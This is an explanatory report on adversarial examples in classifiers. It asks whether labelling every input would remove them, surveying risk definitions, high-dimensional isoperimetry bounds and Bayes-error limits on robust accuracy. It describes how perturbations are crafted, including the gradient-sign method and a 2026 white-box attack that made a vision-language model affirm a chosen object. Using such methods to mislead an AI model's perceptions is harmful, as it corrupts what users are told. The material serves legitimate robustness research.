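# Would labelling every input eliminate adversarial examples? Theoretical and empirical limits on classifier robustness

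## What the question asks and how adversarial error is defined

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs with many weights that developers tune until the outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, calls the use of such inputs an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts the training data.

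The best-known picture of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern of noise, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. (A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the picture with these figures.) To make the noise, they worked out for each number in the image which direction of change would increase the network's training loss J, and then moved every number by the same small step ε in that direction:

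η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the noise, θ the network's weights, x the image and y its label. The step was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an image that stores each value in 8 bits.

Such a small step works because it changes so many values at once. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results, and the weights have average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. For an image of 3,072 values and a step of 0.007, that is about 21.5m, as much as changing 21 or 22 values of average weight from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to explain their errors.

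Current systems still have this problem. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used full access to the weights of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to attack it. They changed no pixel value by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the intensity range. In 38.2% of 469 image pairs, the model's answers named the attacker's chosen object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real object was there.

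The perturbation budget, or radius r, limits the attacker to a maximum change, measured by a stated distance. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance between two inputs, and the l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01 and an l2 distance of about 0.55. For strings of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines robustness in terms of both the distance and the radius, so a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without them.

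Training examples cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, and attackers choose theirs from the rest. A common defence, adversarial training, adds perturbed inputs to the training set and gives each one the label of the original. Goodfellow and colleagues likened this to a learner that can ask for labels on new points, with the human labeller replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". This report asks whether labelling every possible input would eliminate adversarial examples. The answer depends on what counts as an error on a perturbed input and on what "a label for every input" means.

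### Three definitions of adversarial risk

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions of adversarial error then in use into three types. In all three, h is the classifier and c is the true label function, which gives each input its correct class. An input x is drawn at random, and the attacker may replace it with any x′ within distance r. The definitions differ in what h(x′) is compared with to decide whether the attack succeeds.

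- Error-region risk: Pr( some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) )
- Prediction-change risk: Pr( some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ h(x) )
- Corrupted-instance risk: Pr( some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x) )

Three measures of adversarial risk differ in what they compare with the classifier's answer on the changed input. Error-region risk uses the correct label of the changed input. Prediction-change risk uses the classifier's answer on the original input, whether or not that answer was correct. Corrupted-instance risk uses the label of the original input. With a budget of zero, error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk reduce to the ordinary error rate, while prediction-change risk is zero. Robust accuracy, which most experiments report, is one minus the corrupted-instance risk.

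Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which all three definitions agree: the classifier is right on every unperturbed input, and no change within the budget alters the true label. The panda photograph meets both. It still shows a panda after invisible noise is added, so it doesn't matter which label is used as the standard.

The second condition can fail. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, within a budget researchers commonly use for such images. A classifier must still answer "3" under corrupted-instance risk, but must answer "5" under error-region risk. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing a distance to avoid this conflict is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always put inputs of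 the same class nearer to each other than to inputs of another class, so anyone who had it could label each new input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

Prediction-change risk can also make a bad classifier look safe. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output 1 only when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, the learned rule checks 40, and the inputs are uniformly random strings. By their formulas, an attacker needs about 20 flips on average to change the learned rule's output. But the attacker needs at most 6 flips to reach a string on which the learned rule is wrong, by switching on the 5 bits the true rule checks and, if necessary, switching off one that only the learned rule checks.

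Experimenters seldom use error-region risk because they usually have no labels for the perturbed points, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains. Instead, they assume that the original label still holds. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers often confuse the definitions and make claims that only seem to contradict each other. Liu calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant if it does not. The definitions disagree on relevant perturbations.

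The choice of definition also determines what any classifier can achieve. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls error-region risk "exact in the ball" and corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". Its most striking example is parity, where the label records whether the number of ones in some chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those positions changes the label, so with a budget of one flip, the true function itself has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. The later thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that a function that always outputs 0 does better on this measure, with a risk of 1/2 on uniformly random strings. As the budget grows to cover the whole space, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk becomes a constant, while the true function still has the lowest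 error-region risk.

Corrupted-instance risk can reach zero only if inputs of different classes are far enough apart. If a dog and a boat are less than 2r apart in l2 distance, the image halfway between them is within distance r of both, so the definition requires it to be labelled both dog and boat. The thesis suggests that photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, generally satisfy such a separation condition, while handwritten digits may not, because a sloppy 1 can pass for a 7. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to using a single radius for all inputs. They constructed a case with clean labels and well-separated classes in which a radius only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. They propose requiring a constant label around each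 point only as far as the best possible classifier is constant.

Error-region risk is the natural choice for this question because labelling every input would supply c(x′), which experimenters lack. However, most of the empirical evidence is based on corrupted-instance risk.

### Four senses of "every input has a label"

In the strongest sense, labelling every input means making a table of every possible input and its correct label. Digital inputs always form a finite set, so such a table exists in principle.

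In a weaker sense, labelling every input means giving the learner unlimited labelled samples from the natural distribution. This is perhaps what people have in mind when they expect more data to solve the problem. Gourdeau and colleagues showed with a small example why it is not enough. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every natural input, and the true label is either always the first bit or always the second. No number of natural examples can distinguish these two rules, and a learner that picks either one has zero ordinary error. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels, so any classifier is wrong on the resulting string under one of them. Every classifier therefore has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under at least one of the two rules.

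Labels for every point the attacker can reach would close this gap. They need not cover the whole domain, since error-region risk depends only on points within r of some natural input, but they must cover the attacker's full range. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner with access to an oracle that checks whether the classifier matches the truth everywhere within a certain distance of a training example and returns a point of disagreement if it does not. When that distance is strictly smaller than the attacker's budget, robust learning without assumptions about the distribution is impossible for a wide variety of problems, however large the training set. When the two are equal, the paper gives algorithms that succeed. Asking for individual labels near the training examples helped much less. For the "every bit on the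 list" rules on uniformly random strings, the total number of examples and queries must grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip.

In practice, annotators give each input a single label, which is sometimes wrong, and some inputs have no right answer. Labelling every possible input would make these problems worse, because most possible inputs are strange. Gourdeau and colleagues cite 1992 work by Baum and Lang, in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label. The people often found them meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this by giving their ideal labeller an extra "garbage" answer for inputs that belong to no class.

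### The lookup-table argument

If a table gives the correct label for every input in the domain, a classifier can look up each input and return its entry, so that h(x′) = c(x′) for every x′. Then no x′ at any distance from x satisfies h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so there are no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, and the error-region risk is zero.

This holds for every budget, distance and input distribution, regardless of how far apart the classes are. Diochnos and colleagues observe the same for a classifier that is 100% correct, and add that its risk under the other two definitions may still be large. For a correct table, both of those risks equal the chance that x lies within r of an input whose true label differs from x's.

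For example, suppose the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, all equally likely, and the true label is the majority bit, so 011 has label 1 and 001 has label 0. The attacker can flip one bit. Flipping one bit of 000 or 111 leaves the majority unchanged, but each of the other six strings has a neighbour with the opposite label. For instance, flipping the middle bit of 001 gives 011. The correct table therefore has a prediction-change risk and a corrupted-instance risk of 6/8, although it never gives a wrong answer.

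We can compare the correct table with two faulty classifiers on the same eight strings. One classifier always answers 0, and the other copies a table that mislabels 111 as 0.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct majority table | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always 0 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Table with 111 recorded as 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

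The useless constant classifier scores better than the correct table under corrupted-instance risk and perfectly under prediction-change risk. The correct table ranks first only under error-region risk.

### Why the table cannot exist for images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. There are therefore 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no one could label every image or store the labels.

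Labelling only the points an attacker can reach does not help much. If each of an image's 3,072 values can move by at most one of its 256 levels, it can go down, stay the same or go up, so the image has up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. With the four-level budget that Zhang and colleagues used, it has up to 9³⁰⁷², about 10²⁹³¹. A short program that supplied the correct label for any variant on demand would avoid the need to store the labels, but it would already be the perfect classifier.

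So for images the lookup table is a thought experiment, and a learner has to infer the labels of nearly all inputs from a few labelled ones.

### How the argument can fail

The argument assumes the recorded labels are right. If some are wrong, a classifier that copies the table copies the mistakes too, and its error-region risk is the chance that an input lies within r of a wrong entry. In the majority example, one wrong label among the eight strings put half of them within one flip of an error. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a much smaller share of errors can lie close to most inputs, an effect called concentration of measure. Xiong and colleagues count label noise among the properties of data that affect robustness.

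Some inputs may have no correct label. A blurred digit might be a 1 or a 7, and one can then give only a probability for each. Even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong on such inputs, and the error that remains is the Bayes error. Error-region risk is not well defined when x′ is such an input, because there is no c(x′) to compare with the classifier's answer. Corrupted-instance risk is still defined, because it compares the classifier's answer with whatever label the original input received.

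A table that labels every input correctly has no errors for an attacker to find. If the classes lie very close together, though, a tiny change to the input can still change the correct answer, as it does for six of the eight strings in the majority example. Whether that counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition, but the instability may matter either way to a user whose camera adds a little noise to every picture.

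Finally, the learner may not reproduce the table. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a neural network with one hidden layer of enough units can represent any function to any desired accuracy, whereas a shallow linear model cannot keep its output constant near each training point while giving different points different outputs. The theorem behind the first claim guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, even when every entry in the table has a label, as in one aircraft collision-avoidance system.

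## Theorems that bound every classifier through high-dimensional geometry

A learner that reproduces most, but not all, of the label table still mislabels some inputs. Several theorems limit how far those errors can lie from the other inputs. They hold for every classifier, regardless of its design or training, because they depend only on the geometry of the input space and how the inputs are distributed in it.

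### Isoperimetry and concentration of measure

An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest boundary that a region of a given size can have. In the plane, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with the same area, so adding a thin strip around its edge increases its area the least. A region's r-expansion is the region together with every point within distance r of it. If the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, its r-expansion is the set of inputs that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong by moving them at most r. The error-region risk is the probability that an input falls in this expanded set.

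In high dimensions, a thin strip at the edge of a region can hold most of its volume. In the plane, a disc of radius 0.99 has 98% of the area of a disc of radius 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has less than one part in 10¹³ of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so nearly all of the larger ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region holds half of the probability, almost all of the rest lies within a short distance of it.

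### The Boolean cube

The Boolean cube is the set of all n-bit strings, with Hamming distance between them. A Hamming ball, the cube's equivalent of a circle, contains every string within a certain number of bit flips of a central string. Results from the 1960s show that no region of the same size expands more slowly than a Hamming ball, and Diochnos and colleagues used these results to bound error-region risk.

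Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 bits, all equally likely. A Hamming ball around the all-zeros string contains the strings with at most some number of ones. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so a ball that holds half of the strings extends to about 5,000 ones. Expanding it by k flips adds the strings with up to k more ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the share still outside is at most

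exp(−2k²/n)

This falls to 1% at k = √(n·ln(100)/2), or about 152. Other regions of the same size expand at least as fast, so at least 99% of all strings lie within about 152 flips of any region that fills half the cube. (A direct calculation lowers the figure to about 117.) Two random strings differ in about 5,000 positions, so 152 flips is a short distance.

The region can be one of the classes. If the true labels divide the cube into two equal classes, at most 1% of all strings are in class 0 and more than 152 flips from class 1, and the same is true with the classes swapped. At least 98% of strings are therefore within 152 flips of the other class. Even a lookup table that labels every string correctly has a prediction-change risk and a corrupted-instance risk of at least 98% when an adversary can make up to 152 flips.

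The region can also be the set of errors, which is usually much smaller. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the strings, at least half of all strings lie within √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) flips of an error.

| Share of the 10,000-bit strings that the classifier gets wrong | Flips that bring at least half of all strings to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 152 |
| 1 in a million | 263 |
| 1 in a billion | 322 |
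| e⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 500 |

A classifier needs an error rate below about e⁻⁵⁰ to keep half of all strings more than 500 flips from an error. Lowering the error rate toward this level adds little safety, because doubling the distance in this formula requires reducing the error rate to its fourth power, for example from 1% to one in 100 million.

Labelling almost every string correctly is therefore not enough to eliminate adversarial examples on this cube. A table with correct labels for all but e⁻⁵⁰ of the strings still has about 10²⁹⁸⁸ wrong entries, and however these are arranged, at least half of all strings are within 500 flips of one. However, the theorem requires an error rate above zero, so it does not apply to a completely correct table. The bound also weakens as errors become rarer. If only one string has a wrong label, nearly all the others are around 5,000 flips from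 it.

### Other spaces that concentrate

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result to any space where measure concentrates. Its bounds use the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the probability that can lie more than b away from a region holding at least half of it. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), perturbations of up to b₁ give an error-region risk above 1/2. Allowing a further b₂ raises the risk to at least 1 − α(b₂).

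The proof is by contradiction. Call an input safe if it is more than b₁ from every error, and suppose the risk at budget b₁ were 1/2 or less. Safe inputs would then hold at least half of the probability, so all but α(b₁) of the probability would lie within b₁ of a safe input. But the errors hold more than α(b₁), so at least one error would lie within b₁ of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of safe. The inputs within b₁ of an error must therefore hold more than half of the probability, and expanding that region by b₂ covers nearly everything else.

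Spaces with this property include the surface of a sphere, the Gaussian distribution and the set of orderings of a list. They also include any space whose inputs consist of n independent parts, whatever the distribution of each part. There, an attacker needs to change on the order of √n parts, unless the original error rate is extremely small. Independence is a strong condition, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not meet it.

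Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, applies the same reasoning to one class at a time. The class must satisfy a technical condition that holds for Gaussian distributions, for many other single-peaked distributions and for smooth transformations of these. Each class has a natural noise level σ, which for a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction is the standard deviation. If the classifier has an error rate of err on the class, robust accuracy starts to collapse at a budget of

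σ · √(2·ln(1/err))

At an error rate of 1%, this threshold is about 3σ. If the budget exceeds the threshold by 2σ, robust accuracy on the class is at most e⁻², or about 14%. Lowering the error rate to e⁻⁵⁰ raises the threshold only to 10σ. This matches the result for the Boolean cube, where the same error rate gave 500 flips, which is 10 times the standard deviation of 50 in the number of ones. If the classifier makes no errors on the class, the threshold is infinite, so this theorem doesn't limit a perfect classifier either.

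### Images as points in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a bound that does apply to perfect classifiers. They treat an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each pixel value, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The theorem covers any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. Draw a random image from the class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that some image within an l2 distance of ε receives a different label, is at least

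1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the isoperimetric inequality behind it gives π, which is also the constant in the paper's introduction.

For a budget of 10, the term that multiplies U is about 6 × 10⁻¹³⁹. Almost every image in the class is therefore vulnerable unless the class is so concentrated that U is near 10¹³⁸. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so a change of the same size becomes less noticeable as images get larger. An l2 change of 10, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 0.18, or about 46 of its 256 levels, which anyone would see. The same change spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by 0.026, or about 7 levels.

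The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier because Shafahi and colleagues compare the label given to a perturbed image with the class of the original, as corrupted-instance risk does. For a table that labels every input correctly, the theorem implies that an image with a different true label lies within the perturbation budget. The table labels that image correctly, so the table's error-region risk is still zero.

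Letting the classifier answer "don't know" on strange images does not fully solve the problem. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the labelled classes could then fill a small part of the cube and lie far apart, but an attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region.

The bound is much weaker for l-infinity budgets, which many experiments use. For example, a classifier might only check whether one pixel value is above 0.5. With an l-infinity budget of 0.03, an attacker can change its output only when that value is between 0.47 and 0.53, which is true of 6% of evenly spread images, however many pixels there are. So no theorem about all classifiers on the cube can show that more than 6% of images are vulnerable at this budget when the two classes are equal in size. Shafahi and colleagues also found regions whose l-infinity expansion nearly matches their bound, so a tighter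 proof could not improve it much.

The same kind of rule is a counterexample to a statement in the introduction to Dohmatob's paper, which gives an l-infinity threshold smaller by a factor of √p for inputs with p coordinates. Suppose 10,000 coordinates follow independent Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ, and a classifier errs only when the first coordinate is more than 2.33σ above its mean, which happens 1% of the time. The stated threshold is 0.03σ, but moving every coordinate by that amount raises the error rate only from 1% to about 1.1%.

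### A bound for all digital images, and for people

Real digital images have a finite number of values, and Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a bound by counting them. They consider all possible images with n × n pixels and h colour channels, and any class that contains at most half of them. The share of images in the class that keep their label under every change to

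2 + n · √(h·ln(2/r)/2)

values is less than r. For colour images with 224 × 224 pixels and r = 1%, this comes to 633 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%. Each of the changed values may move by any amount, for example from black to white.

To see why, suppose that 1% of the class could withstand any such change, and call these images the core. Every image within 633 changes of the core would then belong to the class. But isoperimetry implies that there are more than 100 times as many of these images as there are in the core, so they would outnumber the class that contains them, which is impossible. Unlike the error-region bound of Diochnos and colleagues, this argument works for classes that make up a tiny share of all images.

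A very simple classifier, which checks whether the sum of all the values in the image is above half of its maximum, comes close to the limit. By Dai and Gifford's formulas, at least half of the images in one of its classes withstand any change to 46 values at this image size, while no classifier can achieve that for 325 values. Proving that a particular classifier is much more fragile than this would require more specific knowledge of it.

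The bound applies to human vision too. Dai and Gifford imagine a classifier consisting of a person who looks at images on a monitor and gives each one a label or no label, repeating the earlier answer if an image comes up again. Most possible images look like random static, so the person would presumably leave at least half of them unlabelled. The theorem then covers the class of labelled images, and a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label. This change may be visible. Dai and Gifford give the example of line drawings, in which a number of dark pixels proportional to the width of the image creates something recognisable on a blank page.

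This theorem covers more classifiers than the others but is less informative about photographs, because it counts all possible images equally. Nearly all the images that a person would call a dog contain so much static that the dog is barely recognizable. Clear photographs are such a small share of the class that a classifier could be robust on all of them without violating the bound.

### Images from a smooth generator

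Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a more realistic distribution. They assume that a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into an image, produces the data. The numbers are independent and Gaussian, and the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. Isoperimetry shows that most lists lie near one that leads to a different label, and smoothness implies that the two images are also near each other. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

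1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has size about √d, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

Fawzi and colleagues use prediction-change risk, so their bound covers even a perfect classifier. They also proved that two classifiers that agree on almost all images share most of these vulnerabilities, meaning that the same small change alters both answers. One of the two can be the true label function, so the small changes that the theorem guarantees may actually change the image's true class.

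They also compared the bound with actual networks. Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100, they calculated that a change of 10% of the image's size is enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of images. For a quarter of the images, a change of 0.02% was enough to fool a standard network, and 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained one. These 2018 networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound required, so most of their weakness must have had another cause.

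Some of the gap comes from changes that produce images the generator cannot make. When Fawzi and colleagues allowed only changes from one generated image to another, the attacker needed a change of 0.6% to fool the standard network. They proved that a classifier can keep at least half of this robustness against arbitrary changes by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can make. That would raise the change an attacker needs from 0.02% to about 0.3%, without changing the labels of generated images.

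Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural photographs, because the theorem would apply to people too. At d = 100 there is no conflict, since the bound still allows robustness to fairly large changes.

### Whether real data fill the space

These bounds are strong only when the data spread out over many dimensions. For example, a dataset of grey images with 3,072 values each could have two classes, a dark class of all images within an l2 distance of 1 from a uniform 0.25 and a bright class of all those within 1 of a uniform 0.75. The centres are 27.7 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearer centre is correct on every image and remains correct after any change of up to 12.8 in l2 distance.

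This does not contradict the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, because each class occupies such a small part of the cube that U exceeds 10³⁴⁰⁰. This classifier's boundary still passes close to almost every point in the cube. More than 99% of images of random static lie within a distance of 1 of it, because their average brightness is almost exactly 0.5. But the static belongs to neither class, and the images in both classes are far from the boundary.

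A much milder restriction is enough to make the bound useless at a budget of 10. If a class spreads evenly over the part of the cube where all 3,072 values are below 0.9, U is above 10¹⁴⁰. A large U leaves robustness possible but does not prove it, because if all the classes lie in the same smaller cube, the theorem can be applied again inside it with only slightly different numbers.

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the number of dimensions or the spread of the data matters more for robustness. They enlarged the 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical ones, which adds dimensions but no new variation. They proved that the limit on robustness for all classifiers, measured in l2 distance, grows by exactly the factor b. The l2 norm of the images grows by the same factor, so enlarging the digits makes the problem neither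 easier nor harder. The proof converts classifiers from one image size to the other. For example, averaging each block turns a change of l2 size bε in the large image into a change of at most ε in the small one, so a robust classifier for small digits also works on large ones.

Networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained in the standard way became much easier to fool as the digit images grew larger. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the networks doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra fragility of the standard networks came from how they were trained.

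They then compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values), both in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the greater variety of the photographs, since neighbouring pixels are much more strongly correlated in the digits, which therefore fill less of the space. The comparison rules out the number of dimensions as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence for theirs, because the two datasets differ in many other ways and nobody knows the value of U for either. Other researchers have tried to estimate concentration directly from image datasets.

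The density is hard to define for photographs because they may lie on a thin surface within the cube. If they do, U is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which thickens the surface and makes the density finite. The theorem then covers the noisy images, but its guarantee is weaker when U is larger.

### Why random noise does not find nearby errors

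If most inputs lie close to an error, one might expect to find it by adding random noise to an input and checking the labels of the results. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, showed why this usually fails. Suppose an input is at a distance ε from a flat boundary, and one samples random points within a larger distance δ of the input. The probability that a sample lies across the boundary is at most

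½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With 3,072 dimensions, this probability is below 10⁻¹⁹² for noise up to twice the distance to the boundary, and about one in ten million for noise up to ten times that distance. It is small again because of concentration. A random change spreads its length across all the dimensions, so it typically moves only about 1/55 of its length toward the boundary, while an attacker moves straight there.

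Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a typical test accuracy of 96%, and found a successful attack for about 90% of test images. They then added random noise to each vulnerable image 2,000 times. With noise up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack, at least one attempt caused an error on 0.17% of these images. The figure rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. For a network trained on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the figure at ten times the size was only 2.5%.

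If the boundary were flat, 2,000 samples at ten times the distance should find an error for about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they found one for 41% of the images. The boundaries of these networks must therefore curve or have other errors nearby. Random sampling still missed most of the vulnerable images at the smaller sizes. Adding random noise to the training images lowered accuracy considerably without making attacks much harder.

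Labelling random points around each training image is therefore an inefficient way to find the errors an attacker would use. A classifier can label thousands of sampled neighbours without error and still misclassify a point closer to the image than any of them.

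## Theorems about the best possible classifier when classes overlap or interleave

More labels can improve a learner only up to the performance of the best possible classifier. One group of theorems therefore concerns how robust that classifier can be when the designer already knows the probability of every combination of input and label. Any remaining risk can arise because some inputs have no single correct label or because inputs with different correct labels lie close together, but not because labels are missing. Nearly all of these theorems use corrupted-instance risk, which compares the classifier's answer on a perturbed input with the label of the original input.

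### Ambiguous labels and the Bayes error

With two classes, 0 and 1, the conditional label probability η(x) is the probability that input x has label 1. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error, outputs 1 when η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It is wrong on x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs.

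For example, suppose that 45% of the images in a collection are clear 1s, 45% are clear 7s and 10% are blurred, and that 60% of the blurred images were meant as 1s, whichever blurred image we look at. The Bayes classifier labels every blurred image a 1 and is wrong on 40% of them, so the Bayes error is 4%. No table of labels can get a classifier below this error, and a table with one label per image can lead to a higher one. If annotators record what one writer meant by each blurred image, a classifier that copies the table will be wrong about what the next writer of the same image meant in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, for a total error of 4.8%. The scattered labels also put errors close to other images, which is one way that fitting wrong labels harms robustness.

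An attacker increases the error that ambiguity causes. Suppose the clear 1s, the blurred images and the clear 7s lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the attacker can move any image by up to 0.5. The attacker can then move a blurred image to 0.5, which a clear 1 can also reach, or to 1.5, which a clear 7 can also reach. To classify the blurred 1s correctly under attack, the classifier would have to answer 1 at both points, and the attacker could then make it misclassify every clear 7. The best classifier gets all the clear images right under attack but can be made to misclassify every blurred one. Its robust error is 10%, two and a half times the Bayes error.

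### Blurring the data to bound robust accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They blur each class's distribution by spreading every input's probability evenly over all points within the budget. The Bayes error of the blurred data is at least as high as that of the original data.

The Bayes classifier predicts the most likely class at each point, so its accuracy is the total of the largest class probabilities across all points. Blurring replaces each class's probability at a point with its average over the neighbourhood. The largest of these averages cannot exceed the average of the largest values, so blurring cannot increase accuracy. Suppose one point has probability 0.3 for class A and 0.1 for class B, and a neighbouring point has 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The Bayes classifier's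 accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. After averaging, both points have 0.25 for each class, so accuracy falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the error rises from 30% to 50%.

Robust error is at least the Bayes error of the blurred data, because an attacker can add random noise, and the Bayes error of the blurred data is at least the original Bayes error. This supports Zhang and Sun's conclusion, although their argument that training for robustness amounts to fitting the blurred data isn't quite right. Blurring describes random noise, while robustness concerns the worst point within the budget.

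The size of the increase depends on how sharply the class probabilities vary. Moons and Chan are artificial datasets with two classes and two values per input. With an l-infinity budget of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan. The densities in Chan change abruptly near the centre, and blurring reversed which class was more common there.

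To estimate the highest possible robust accuracy, Zhang and Sun go through the following steps:

1. Blur the distribution of each class over the budget.
2. Give each point the class that is most likely there in the blurred data.
3. Mark every point that lies within the budget of a change of class.
4. Count all the blurred probability at the marked points as error. At the other points, count only the probability of the less likely classes.
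5. Subtract the total from 1.

They compared the results with those of networks they had trained to be provably robust. The last column of the table gives certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a program could prove that the network's answer is correct and stays the same under every perturbation within the budget.

| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Bayes error | Calculated limit on robust accuracy | Certified robust accuracy of a trained network |
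|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 8.5% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.1 | 3–5% | about 75% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3–5% | 67.5% | 60.1% |

The best certified accuracy other researchers had published for CIFAR-10 at this budget rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is also below the calculated limit. The trained network also stayed below the limit on Chan.

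The figures for images are much less certain than the one for Moons, whose distribution has an exact formula. For FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known image. If the bumps are too wide, they overlap and create ambiguity that the real images may not have. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, so it is hard to tell how wide the bumps should be.

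Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which a classifier is robust at an input only if it is right about every example that could occur within the budget. An ambiguous input always fails this test, because at least one of its possible labels differs from the classifier's answer. The robust error is therefore at least the share of ambiguous inputs, which is 10% in the digits example. If only the Bayes error is known, multiplying it by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, gives a lower bound on the robust error, because the Bayes classifier is wrong on an ambiguous input with probability at most (K − 1)/K. For the digits, this bound is 8%.

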